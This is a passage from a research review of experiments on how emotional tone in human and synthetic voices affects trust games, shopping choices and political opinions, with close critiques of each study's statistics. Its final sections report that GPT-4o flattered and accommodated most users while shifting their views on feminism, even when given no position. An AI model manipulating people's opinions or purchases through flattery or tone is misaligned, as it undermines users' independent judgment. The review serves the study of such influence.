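In an investment game, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Suppose a player has 10 units and sends 6, so the partner receives 18. If he returns 9, the player ends with 4 + 9 = 13 units and has gained from trusting him. If he returns only 3, she ends with 7 and would have done better to keep everything.

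In the experiments on voices, the partner is a computer program that plays recordings. The player hears the partner speak, decides how much money to send and then sees how much comes back. A "generous" program always returns more than the player sent, and a "mean" one usually returns less. After a few rounds, the player has good evidence of how far to trust the partner, and the experimenter can see whether the voice still makes a difference.

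The amount a player sends also depends on how much they enjoy taking risks, so in a small experiment a few risk-takers in one group can create a difference between groups that the voice did not cause.

### Two experiments with cheerful voices

*If your device could smile* (Torre, Goslin and White, 2020) reported that players invested more in a partner with a smiling voice. The effect persisted even as players saw more evidence that the partner was untrustworthy. Torre's doctoral thesis, *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (2017), describes a game with the same design and main result. The two probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

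The 2020 paper is about artificial agents, but the voices in the thesis were recordings of humans. Torre recorded four women, two with a standard southern English accent and two with a Birmingham accent. She had them read sentences normally, then showed them funny videos and asked them to read the sentences again while sounding amused. The analysis covered 108 students, who each played one 20-round game with a smiling voice and another with a non-smiling voice.

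On average, players sent £4.58 per round to the smiling voices and £4.38 to the others, a difference of 20 pence, or about 5%. By comparison, they sent £2.32 more to generous partners than to mean ones. The smile made a clearer difference with mean partners (£3.41 against £3.20) than with generous ones, where chance could explain the gap. Torre had expected the opposite, reasoning that people would resent a partner who sounded happy while cheating them.

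The timing of the smile may explain why they did not. In *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) point out that a smile tends to soften people's reactions when it comes before a decision, but to provoke people when it comes after someone has behaved badly. Torre's players heard the voice before each investment, so an amused tone could suggest that the next round would go better. The same tone just after a poor return might have sounded like gloating.

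Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) ran a similar game in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* and found no such benefit. They also used recordings of a human, a man with a standard southern English accent who said short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" cheerfully or neutrally. Each of the 80 players heard only one version and played 20 rounds. The players believed their success would determine a bonus, but everyone received the maximum of £1.20.

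The cheerful version sounded more trustworthy. In a separate test, 24 people rated it 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, while another 24 rated the neutral version 4.17, a difference of almost one standard deviation, which is large by convention. In the game, however, players with a generous partner sent 7.68 units out of 10 to the cheerful voice and 7.61 to the neutral one. Players with a mean partner sent slightly less to the cheerful voice (4.00 against 4.46).

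Knight and colleagues tested whether the voice had any influence by using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. It was 0.096, so the results were about ten times as likely if only the partner's behaviour mattered as if the voice mattered too. The result for the first round, when players had only the voice to go on, was inconclusive. Players sent an average of 6.15 units to the cheerful voice and 5.70 to the neutral one. The Bayes factor for that round was 0.340, and the researchers counted only values below 0.33 as evidence of no effect.

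| | Torre | Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 108 students, two games each | 80 people online, one game each |
| Voices | Recordings of four women | Recordings of one man |
| Accents | Standard southern English and Birmingham | Standard southern English |
| What the partner said | Long sentences about the game and trust | Short greetings |
| Average pitch, neutral and cheerful | 191 and 206 Hz | 117 and 160 Hz |
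| Trust ratings out of 7, neutral and cheerful | 4.09 and 4.61, from the players | 4.17 and 5.29, from other listeners |
| Average investment, neutral and cheerful | £4.38 and £4.58 | 6.0 and 5.8 units |

The cheerful tone raised ratings by about half a point in Torre's experiment and by more than a full point in Knight's. Yet investments rose only in Torre's, so ratings were not a good guide to behaviour across the two experiments.

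### Why the results differ

Knight and colleagues suggest that the words may have mattered. Torre's partners made promises, for example that they fully intended to repay the player's trust. A player could use the tone to judge whether such a promise was sincere, an inference about the speaker described in the previous section. "Get ready, it's me" promises nothing, so a cheerful delivery gives the player less to interpret. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, tone would matter most when a voice is asking for something, which is the situation that concerns regulators. But neither experiment varied the words and the tone independently, so neither can confirm it.

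Accent is a less convincing explanation. Knight and colleagues note that Torre's use of regional accents could have evoked social stereotypes. With mean partners, though, smiling seemed to help only the standard southern speakers, who received £3.27 when smiling and £2.84 when not. The Birmingham speakers received £3.56 either way. Knight's speaker also had a standard southern accent, yet sounding cheerful earned him no extra money.

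The size of the experiments can account for much of the conflict. Knight's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to +0.5 units for the effect of the cheerful voice. A 5% increase like Torre's would be about 0.3 units, well inside that range. An experiment in which each player hears one voice would need more than 500 players per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting such an increase, and Knight and colleagues had 40. Their Bayes factor is good evidence against a large effect, but their data cannot rule out one as small as Torre's.

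Torre's design was more sensitive because each player heard both a smiling and a non-smiling voice, which removes many of the differences between cautious and bold players from the comparison. However, hearing both voices may have let some players guess the study's purpose.

Torre's finding has its own weaknesses. Because of a playback error, one Birmingham speaker voiced only generous partners and the other only mean ones, so the effects of those two voices can't be separated from the effects of the partners' behaviour. When Torre analysed the standard southern speakers alone, the smile had no detectable effect, but that analysis used only half the data and compared different people with each other, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The follow-up tests that compared the smile's effect in different accents also treated each of the 4,320 rounds as a separate observation. A player's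 20 decisions in one game tend to be similar, so counting them separately makes a difference look more certain than it is.

Knight's experiment used one speaker and Torre's used four, so it is hard to tell a general effect of cheerfulness from the peculiarities of a few people's voices. Torre's two standard southern speakers received £4.76 and £4.11, a gap three times the size of the smile's effect, and listeners thought the one who received less sounded happier.

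The experiments suggest that a cheerful human voice raises investments by a few per cent at most. Neither used a synthetic voice, so they provide even less evidence about those. In another experiment, from Torre's thesis, a small humanoid robot spoke in either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one. People generally judged the robot more trustworthy with the synthetic voice, perhaps because that voice suited a robot better, but the experiment did not vary the emotion in the voice. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray also used investment games with artificial speech, but they studied clones of the listener's own voice.

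### When the voice does affect investments

Other properties of a voice seem to affect investments more reliably than cheerfulness does. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, Torre, White and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 women with four British accents. Players started each round with a notional £8 and sent an average of £4.55 to speakers with the standard southern accent, but only £4.14 to £4.26 to speakers from Plymouth, London and Birmingham. The researchers had expected the accent to matter less as players learned how their partner behaved, but it still made a difference after 20 rounds.

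In the same experiment, players' ratings did not always match their investments. When they later rated other speakers with the same four accents, they found the Birmingham accent the least trustworthy. But in the game, they had sent generous partners with that accent £6.29 on average, exactly as much as generous partners with the standard accent. Birmingham speakers received the least only when they were mean.

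At first, higher-pitched voices appeared to attract more money. That effect disappeared when Torre and colleagues removed one Birmingham speaker from the analysis, who had the lowest pitch and talked far more slowly than anyone else. Among the remaining speakers, players instead sent more money to those who talked more slowly.

Research on pitch in other games supports the first result. PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money* describes experiments in which listeners were more likely to choose speakers with higher voices as financial partners, and sent them more money. This held for men's and women's voices, in both low-risk and high-risk games. Yet Knight's speaker raised his pitch by more than five semitones when he sounded cheerful, and players did not send him any more. Listeners choosing among several speakers may act on a slight preference because they lose nothing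 by picking the voice they like better. Knight's players had only one partner and had to decide how much to risk on him. Someone using a shopping assistant is usually in the same position as Knight's players.

People can also invest more when they like a voice. PsyPost's *New study indicates that vocal attractiveness can influence cooperative behavior* (2022) reports on an experiment at a Chinese university, in which 64 people played a trust game with partners represented by 80 recorded voices. Players were more likely to invest in partners with attractive voices. This is the best evidence here that an appealing voice can increase investment, and the large number of speakers makes it less likely that one unusual voice produced the result. But the attractive and unattractive voices belonged to different people, who would have differed in much more than tone. The experiment is therefore better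 evidence for choosing a speaker with an attractive voice than for making a given speaker sound happier.

Investment games also leave out much of what an assistant does, because the player gets no advice. Torre, Carrigan and colleagues used a task that includes it. Visitors to a Dublin museum ranked objects by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon, heard a virtual character argue for a different order, and could then change their ranking. The character could smile with its face, its voice, both or neither. Exploratory results from three experiments, with 776 visitors in all, suggest that people respond differently to a smile they can both see and hear than to one in the face or voice alone. Findings about a voice on a loudspeaker may therefore not apply to an assistant with an animated face.

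### Repeated use

A 20-round game takes a few minutes, but people may talk to the same assistant every day for years. They could stop noticing its tone, or they could become attached to the assistant. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

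At first, people who used either voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In all the groups, heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The chatbot also composed its own replies, so the two voices could differ in wording as well as tone. The trial did not measure whether participants followed the chatbot's recommendations. Someone can become attached to a voice without taking its advice about money, so an experiment on that question would have to record what users buy or invest over several weeks.

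## Buying and choosing between options

Shopping experiments come closer than investment games to what a voice assistant does. The shopping experiments differ most in whether a decision cost participants money. In one German experiment, people spent money they could otherwise have taken home. In the others, they picked the more appealing of two meals, clicked on options on a mock website or rated how likely they were to buy something.

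### Spending a real budget

Kaiser and Schallner (2022), in *The impact of emotional voice assistants on consumers' shopping attitude and behavior*, asked whether shoppers take on a voice assistant's emotion and buy differently as a result. Both worked at the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM). According to NIM's project web page, *Artificial Voices in Human Choices*, 213 students at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg took part in November 2019.

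Each student received 10 euros to spend in an online shop the researchers had programmed. They had to buy an eraser, a pen and a notepad, each sold in several qualities, including an expensive premium version. At checkout, the shop offered an electrical item as a special deal. Students took home what they bought and kept the rest of the budget in cash, so accepting the special offer cost them money.

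The researchers trained a text-to-speech system on 29 hours of German speech, then used two hours of recordings by an actress to adapt it to three tones: excited, happy, and "uninvolved", which served as the neutral voice. Excitement and happiness are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal, so the design could partly separate the effects of arousal from those of valence. In a separate test, 121 university students identified the tone correctly 90% of the time, and 224 online workers, who did not need to know German, did so 71% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

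Some students shopped without any voice. The others heard either the actress's own recordings or the synthetic voice, in one of the three tones. A sensor measured their heart rate while they shopped, and questionnaires covered their mood and their opinions of the voice and the shop.

Students who heard a happy voice felt most positive, rated the shopping experience best and were most satisfied. Those who heard an excited voice became most aroused and "seemed to buy more impulsively", according to the paper.

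Students found the actress's recordings more natural and likable than the synthetic voice, but the synthetic voice had no negative effect on their attitudes or purchases. They shopped faster and more impulsively with either voice than with none.

The researchers had already described this experiment more confidently in a German magazine for market researchers. In *Der Ton macht den Einkauf zum Erlebnis* ("The tone makes shopping an experience"), Kaiser and Schallner (2020) wrote that students who heard the excited voice were clearly more impulsive in buying the special offer, spent more money overall and chose more premium products as a result. They advised marketers who want to increase sales to use such a voice. The 2022 paper uses only the word "seemed" for the effect on impulsive buying, and its text does not mention total spending or premium products. Both publications describe the same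 students, so new laboratory data cannot explain the change. Perhaps the differences were too uncertain to state firmly in an academic paper. Near the end of the magazine article, the researchers also wrote that the results need confirming with larger samples.

The caution was appropriate, because the groups were small. The magazine article reports 206 usable sets of data. If the students were spread evenly over the seven conditions (no voice, three recorded tones and three synthetic ones), each condition had about 30, or about 60 per tone with the recorded and synthetic versions combined. Suppose 30% of students accept the special offer when the voice is uninvolved. With 60 students per tone, the excited voice would have to raise that figure to about 55% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting its influence. The experiment would usually miss an effect of 5 or 10 percentage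 points.

Kaiser and Schallner therefore repeated the experiment online with 1,000 students, who heard the synthetic voice in one of the three tones. The happy voice again improved attitudes, and the excited voice increased "the impulsiveness to buy the special offer"; both effects were statistically significant. With about 330 students per tone, the online experiment was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to roughly 40%, so it is much stronger evidence than the laboratory result.

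However, the paper covers the repeat in three sentences and gives no figures for it, so readers cannot tell whether the excited voice led five or twenty more people in every hundred to buy. "Impulsiveness to buy" could mean either the number of people who bought the item or the strength of the urge they reported. The paper also does not say whether the online participants received their purchases and their change. If they did not, the special offer cost them nothing, and the repeat confirmed the effect only for a hypothetical purchase.

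The students' heart rates and moods were consistent with emotional contagion, the first mechanism described earlier. According to the magazine article, the pulse of students who heard the excited voice rose most throughout the shopping trip, including when the special offer appeared, and their arousal was significantly higher than that of the other groups. Mood was most positive with the happy voice, followed by the excited and then the uninvolved voice.

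It is harder to show that the raised pulse caused the purchases. An excited voice may also suggest that the speaker thinks the offer is a bargain, and being about to buy on impulse may itself raise the pulse. The researchers could have separated these explanations by switching the voice off before the special offer and presenting it only as text. If students who had heard the excited voice still bought more, their arousal would be the likelier cause.

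### Choosing the meal that the better voice describes

A shop can also use different voices for different options. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) reports an experiment in which 101 people each made four choices between two meals. In one, for example, they could choose either creamy pasta with mushrooms and spinach or pasta with tomato sauce and herbs. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the descriptions and matched each pair for length and for obvious features such as whether the meals contained meat.

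For 28 of the participants, the same older synthetic voice read both meals. It was Joey, an American male voice from Amazon that joins fragments of recorded speech. For the other 73, Joey read one meal and a more lifelike male voice from a neural network read the other. The researchers varied which voice read which meal. If the voice made no difference, these listeners should have chosen the neural voice's meal about as often as Joey's.

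People chose the neural voice's meals more often. The researchers describe the effect as small to medium, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association between voice and choice) to 1 (a perfect association). The probability of a result at least this strong if the voice made no difference (the *p*-value) was 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The statistical test probably counts each person twice, though. It lists 146 observations, but only 73 people heard both kinds of voice. Another test, which covers everyone, lists 202 observations for 101 people. Someone who picked the neural voice's meal three times out of four would count once as a 3 in favour of that voice and once as a 1 against it. The second number follows from the first, so it adds no information, but the test treats it as if it came from another person.

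If the researchers built the table this way, a reader can correct the result:

- The test statistic (chi-squared) is 10.5. Because every difference between the two rows appears twice, the correct value is half that, or about 5.3.
- The number of independent comparisons in the table falls from four to two.
- With these values, the *p*-value rises from 0.033 to about 0.07, so the result no longer passes the usual threshold.
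- Cramér's V stays at 0.27, because the statistic and the number of observations both halve.

The estimated effect is then the same size, but chance is harder to rule out. A simpler test would check whether people chose the neural voice's meal more than two times out of four on average. This might give a clearer answer because it tests for a shift in one direction.

Even if the effect is real, expressiveness may not have caused it. The neural voices varied much more in pitch, with a standard deviation of 33 or 34 Hz against Joey's 13. But they were also faster, at 150 and 180 words per minute against Joey's 100, and they belonged to different speakers. A separate group of 50 listeners found them easier to understand, more enjoyable and more suitable for suggesting food. These ratings were strongly correlated (0.71 to 0.91), so it is unclear from them which quality mattered. Dubiel and colleagues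 suggest that Joey's slow delivery may have made the meals harder to remember. The neural voices were therefore better overall, and emotional tone was at most part of the difference.

The participants answered the question "Which option do you find more appealing?" and received no meal, so their answers are closer to what this report calls a preference than to a choice. The researchers deliberately used a decision that people make without much thought, and they did not expect the voice to matter to someone who already had a clear favourite.

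Participants had more of a decision to make in an earlier experiment, *Persuasive Synthetic Speech* (Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues, 2020), and the more persuasive-sounding voice had no detectable effect. They used a spoken assistant to book flights in four tasks. After a participant picked a flight, the assistant argued for a different one. One group heard a voice trained on about 12 hours of speech from professional debaters, and the other heard a voice trained on a similar amount of audiobook narration.

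Participants rated the debating voice as significantly more truthful and more involved, but the two groups followed the assistant's recommendations equally often. The audiobook voice was a hard baseline to beat, because audiobook narration is itself expressive and the researchers had shortlisted voices from the two collections that were similar in speed and pitch variation. The voices in the flight experiment therefore differed little in the features that differed most between Joey and the neural voices. Participants also had arguments to consider and an earlier decision to defend, either of which could make them less responsive to the sound of a voice.

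### An increase of 2,027.6%

By far the largest effect comes from a Mandarin study, *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose summary reports that changing the voice altered behaviour by "up to +2027.6%". The researchers used a commercial Chinese speech generator to give female voices an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain delivery, each in normal and exaggerated versions. The 36 participants also heard a neutral voice modelled on ordinary Chinese assistants.

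Participants used a mock website with two parts. In the shopping part, a voice recommended a product, urged them to order, or discouraged them from returning something or leaving a bad review. In the question-answering part, they chose between pieces of information from web pages and judged whether a claim was trustworthy and whether a review was credible. The researchers had checked that the information in this part was false, so a voice that lowered trust made participants less likely to be misled.

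The table shows the main results. The first two tasks measure how many participants picked the option the researchers were trying to promote. The other four use ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Task | Tone | Neutral voice | With the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: choosing the promoted product | Authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3%, or 61.7% when exaggerated |
| Questions: choosing the promoted answer | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3%, or 76.4% when exaggerated |
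| | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Shopping: intention to buy | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| | Friendly | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74, or 3.24 when exaggerated |
| Shopping: trust after the purchase | Emotional | 3.06 | 3.67, or 3.47 when exaggerated |
| | Friendly | 3.29 | 3.85 |
| | Uncertain | 3.23 | 2.88, or 3.06 when exaggerated |
| Questions: trust in a claim | Emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 |
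| | Friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| | Urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| Questions: trust in a review | Emotional | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| | Friendly | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| | Uncertain | 4.52 | 4.67, or 4.57 when exaggerated |

The headline figure of 2,027.6% comes from the first row. When the authoritative voice was exaggerated, the share of participants choosing the promoted product rose from 2.9% to 61.7%, an increase of 58.8 percentage points, or 2,027.6% of the starting figure. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting figure is so small. In the question-answering part, the authoritative voice raised the share by nearly as much, 54.6 points, but the relative increase was only 240.5% because the starting figure was 22.7%.

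The starting figure of 2.9% is one choice out of 34. If two more people had picked that product when the neutral voice described it, the starting figure would have been 8.8% and the headline increase would have been about 600%. The difference would only have fallen from 58.8 to 52.9 percentage points. Percentage points are the better measure here because a few people's choices can cut the relative increase by more than two-thirds.

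Chance cannot plausibly explain the whole increase from about one person in 34 to 21 in 34. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 42 to 76 percentage points. The more serious concern is that other differences between the versions may have contributed to the increase.

The wording was one such difference. Zhang and colleagues say they made small adjustments to the texts to suit the voices. A confident voice may therefore have come with more confident words, and the study cannot separate the effects of voice and wording. The altered voice was also meant to emphasise the promoted option, which may have stood out simply because it sounded different. The study had no condition to test this.

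The neutral voice was meant to sound the same throughout, but the share of participants who chose the promoted option after hearing it ranged from 2.9% to 34.8%. The study's diagram shows the promoted option next to two others, and if participants chose among all three, guessing would lead about 33% of them to it. A figure of 2.9% suggests that the product was unusually unappealing or that the neutral description put people off. The products and questions must have mattered a great deal, and small differences in who heard what could distort the comparison. Several of the other percentages fit groups of only 22 people.

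The ratings have the same weakness. In the intention-to-buy task, the emotional tone raised the average rating by 0.64 points, from 3.12 to 3.76. But the three neutral averages in that task, which should have been about equal, ranged from 2.88 to 3.50, a gap of 0.62. So the apparent effect of adding emotion is hardly larger than the variation between neutral versions.

Each of the six tasks compared the neutral voice with three tones at two strengths, making 36 comparisons. If tone had no effect, about two of these would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers corrected for this in their follow-up tests. After the correction, the results table lists significant differences from the neutral voice only for the two tasks in which participants picked an option. In the rating tasks, the significant follow-up comparisons were between one tone and another. For example, participants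 rated a claim as more trustworthy when the delivery was emotional than when it was friendly or urgent.

So the individual falls in trust are less certain than they look in the table, although the strength of the tone had a significant overall effect in both question-answering tasks that measured trust. The urgent tone produced one of the largest falls, from 4.78 to 3.85. Participants' comments help explain the pattern. One said the friendly voice sounded too casual for the topic, and another said the emotional one made the information seem less objective. In the shopping part, the same two tones raised both the intention to buy and trust after the purchase, so a friendly manner apparently suits a shop assistant better than a source of facts.

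The study also reports that exaggeration often weakened the effect of friendly and emotional tones. This is plausible and resembles the result of the fundraising experiment, in which an overexcited speaker put listeners off. But something other than excess emotion may have caused the decline, because the exaggerated voices were not simply stronger versions of the normal ones. The exaggerated emotional voice had a lower average pitch than the normal one (293 Hz against 323 Hz), and in a preliminary test 24 listeners distinguished normal from exaggerated versions only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

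The voices participants said they preferred were not always the ones that most influenced their choices. In interviews, 20 of the 36 participants favoured passionate and enthusiastic voices for shopping, and one wanted a voice that was warm and "not overly authoritative". Yet the authoritative voice produced the largest increase in product choices.

The participants were young, with an average age of 22.6, and the researchers recruited them through acquaintances, who tend to resemble each other. They took part in a single session on a website where they made no real purchases. The study found no significant overall effect of age on susceptibility, but it was very unlikely to detect one in such a narrow age range. The results justify testing authoritative voices on a larger and more varied group, with the same words in every version, but they do not support the idea that a shop could multiply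 its sales by twenty.

### Recommending products through reviews

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled the material more closely and used a larger sample. They asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant to look for household products, such as dishwasher soap. Each participant heard reviews of six products in one synthetic voice and rated how likely they were to buy each one. Afterwards, they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

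The researchers presented a positive review in either a positive or a neutral tone, and a negative review in either a negative or a neutral tone. They left out mismatched combinations, such as a cheerful voice reading a complaint. They expected emotional delivery to be more persuasive than neutral delivery for both kinds of review.

The results did not support this. For positive reviews, the positive and neutral tones were about equally persuasive. For negative reviews, the neutral tone was more persuasive than the sad or frustrated one and did more to discourage people from buying. According to the paper's summary, "positive or neutral tones" persuaded participants more, but only compared with sad and frustrated voices, which few shops would use to recommend a product. This is not evidence that a cheerful voice sells better than a neutral one.

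Participants' comments suggest why a positive tone had no clear advantage. Some found the positive voice authentic and welcoming and the neutral voice boring. Others thought the neutral voice sounded objective, and one was suspicious of the enthusiastic voice because it seemed to be selling something. A company that could predict which voice each customer would prefer might gain more from tone than the average result suggests.

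As in the experiments on human speakers, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which suggested that tone affected the likelihood of buying by changing how persuasive the voice seemed. The order of the questions weakens this explanation. Participants rated the voice only after rating all the products, so someone who liked the products might have rated the voice as more persuasive for that reason.

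Listeners also responded to the speaker's apparent age and gender, finding a middle-aged woman's voice about 0.4 standard deviations less persuasive than a middle-aged man's or a younger woman's. The researchers made the voices sound older or younger by changing pitch and speed, which also help convey emotion. A developer who slows and lowers a voice to make it calmer may therefore make the speaker sound older too, and listeners could be responding to either change.

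*Empathic voice assistants* (2024), a study of Amazon's Alexa, looked at empathy rather than cheerfulness. People who perceived the assistant as empathic reported a greater intention to delegate tasks to it, ask for its help with decisions and trust its recommendations. When the assistant showed empathy, practical qualities such as ease of use had more influence on families than on people shopping alone. However, an assistant can show empathy through its words as well as its voice, and people who say they intend to delegate their shopping may not actually let an assistant spend their money.

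### Direction, size and circumstances

In these experiments, a synthetic voice could influence decisions about products, but more emotion did not always mean more influence. Excitement increased impulse buying in the German shop, authority had the largest effect in the Mandarin study, and in the product reviews a neutral voice did as well as a positive one and better than a negative one. The best tone seems to depend on the voice's purpose. Arousal may help sell a quick, inexpensive extra that takes little thought, while calm may help when people want to know whether a product has faults, because an emotional reviewer sounds less objective.

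The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The most precise estimate is the 5 percentage points that Van Zant and Berger found with human speakers, and no study of synthetic voices has matched that precision. The German laboratory experiment used real money but had small groups, and its online repeat was large but was reported without figures. In the meal and Mandarin experiments, other things changed along with the tone. The largest effect, 58.8 points, comes from one of the smallest samples and the least controlled comparison, so it is the most likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

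Most of the experiments also used decisions that were easy to sway. The meals were deliberately similar, the special offer was cheap, and the household products were things people buy out of habit. A weak influence can change a choice between two options that a person likes about equally, but it has to be much stronger to overcome a clear preference or a high price. The flight bookings came closest to a considered decision, and there people were no more likely to agree with the voice they found more truthful. These studies did not test whether an excited voice could persuade someone to buy an insurance policy, or persuade the same customer to keep buying extras month after month.

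## Changing opinions on political and social questions

Most adults have views about taxes, immigration or feminism, and many have defended them in arguments. These views are usually firmer than any preference people have about dishwasher soap before an assistant recommends one. Changing them usually takes reasons, so tone of voice may have less influence on them than on shopping choices.

### What tone has to compete with

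People's prior views are one obstacle to changing their opinions. In a British experiment on feminism, described below, 164 people gave their opinion, recorded a short statement of it, and then gave their opinion again. Their two answers correlated at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The arguments themselves also influence opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted the checkable factual claims in thousands of written conversations about British policy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, at 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so other factors may also influence individuals. But they suggest that a pleasant voice would not change opinions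 much in a long political conversation with few factual claims.

How hard people think also affects persuasion, as it does when a voice sounds confident. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion summarised in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), changes in opinion last longer when people think hard about a topic. A ten-minute political debate requires far more thought than a message half-heard while cooking.

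In an online election experiment by Cinar and Kıbrıs, participants choosing between otherwise identical candidates were more likely to pick the one with the lower-pitched voice, especially if both candidates were men. The researchers then measured how far apart the candidates' policies had to be to cancel out this advantage, and found that the gap had to be larger when both candidates were women. Pitch is only one part of emotional tone, but the same method could measure how much policy disagreement a warm or urgent voice can overcome.

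### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

Early research on whether synthetic speech can change attitudes had mixed results. Dubiel and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which human and synthetic speech were about equally persuasive, and a 2004 experiment by some of the same researchers in which arguments were more persuasive in a human voice. Both experiments used synthetic voices far cruder than today's.

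OpenAI ran a much larger test in 2024, when it assessed the risks of GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech with speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 3,800 participants from US states where forecasters expected a safe Senate race, presumably so that the experiment could not sway a close one. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The researchers measured changes in hypothetical party preferences.

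GPT-4o was less persuasive than the human speakers. Its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. Clips and conversations were each compared with a different human baseline, so the higher percentage for clips doesn't mean that AI clips were more persuasive than AI conversations.

A week later, little of the effect remained. OpenAI reports 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, the latter a slight shift in the opposite direction. The text of the system card gives no margins of error for these figures and does not report the immediate effects in the same unit, so readers cannot work out how quickly the effect faded.

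OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as narrowly within the medium range. These ratings don't fairly compare speech with writing, because the company tested text on opinions about particular political topics and voice on party preferences, which are probably harder to shift.

Some outside experts OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous behaviour worried that false information might be more persuasive in audio, especially if a user told the model to speak emotively. OpenAI referred readers to its persuasion test on this point, but the published results do not separate emotive from neutral speech.

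### Written persuasion since 2024

AI systems now persuade people in writing more effectively than human experts do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. AI systems moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

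Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write at a human pace and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

A spoken conversation imposes a similar limit. At 150 words per minute, an assistant would need about two minutes to say 294 words, and many listeners would interrupt. A voice may therefore lose much of AI's advantage in text, unless something about the speech compensates. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken persuasion to future research, but they cite evidence that video adds only a little to the persuasiveness of political text. They also mention a study of video conversations in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make the speaker more persuasive, so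 warmth may add less than people expect.

Written persuasion can also last longer than OpenAI's voice result suggests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a written conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

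Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, with outcomes that included donations and stated support for petitions and organisations. Hackenburg and colleagues, who draw on that work, report that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. Tone might therefore matter more for actions than for opinions, but these experiments used text, so they could not test this.

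### Ten minutes with a cheerful voice

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment from text to speech in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in the UK how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). About three-quarters then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while the rest, the control group, recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to support one side, support the other, or just discuss the question, but never told it to persuade anyone.

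The table shows how far each kind of conversation moved someone who started in the middle of the scale, compared with the control group, and how often the model used certain tactics. Another AI model identified the tactics from the transcripts, and its labels matched a human coder's about 92% of the time in a test sample.

| Position given to GPT-4o | Change in opinion (95% confidence interval) | Introduced new evidence | Addressed the user's own reasons | Flattered and accommodated the user |
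|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Too far | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) | 88% | 52% | 87% |
| None | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) | 73% | 74% | 98% |

The largest change was almost a full point, or about 0.36 standard deviations of the participants' initial opinions. The other two changes were about 0.14 standard deviations. Even when the model had no position to argue for, it moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

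People who disagreed with the "not far enough" argument changed their views most. The estimates imply a shift of about 1.7 points for someone who started at 8, but only 0.2 for someone who started at 2 and already largely agreed. Listeners with strong opposing views still shifted, perhaps because they had more room to change.

The model was less effective when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It also addressed the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that this position clashed with tendencies the model had acquired in training, but they acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for it.

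Everyone heard the same OpenAI voice, which was always instructed to speak in a cheerful, positive tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cheerful synthetic voice can deliver arguments that change opinions, but it did not test whether a neutral or worried voice would have done better. The cheerful tone may also have contributed to the difference between the two positions, if it suited one better than the other.

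### Flattery and the feeling of being persuaded

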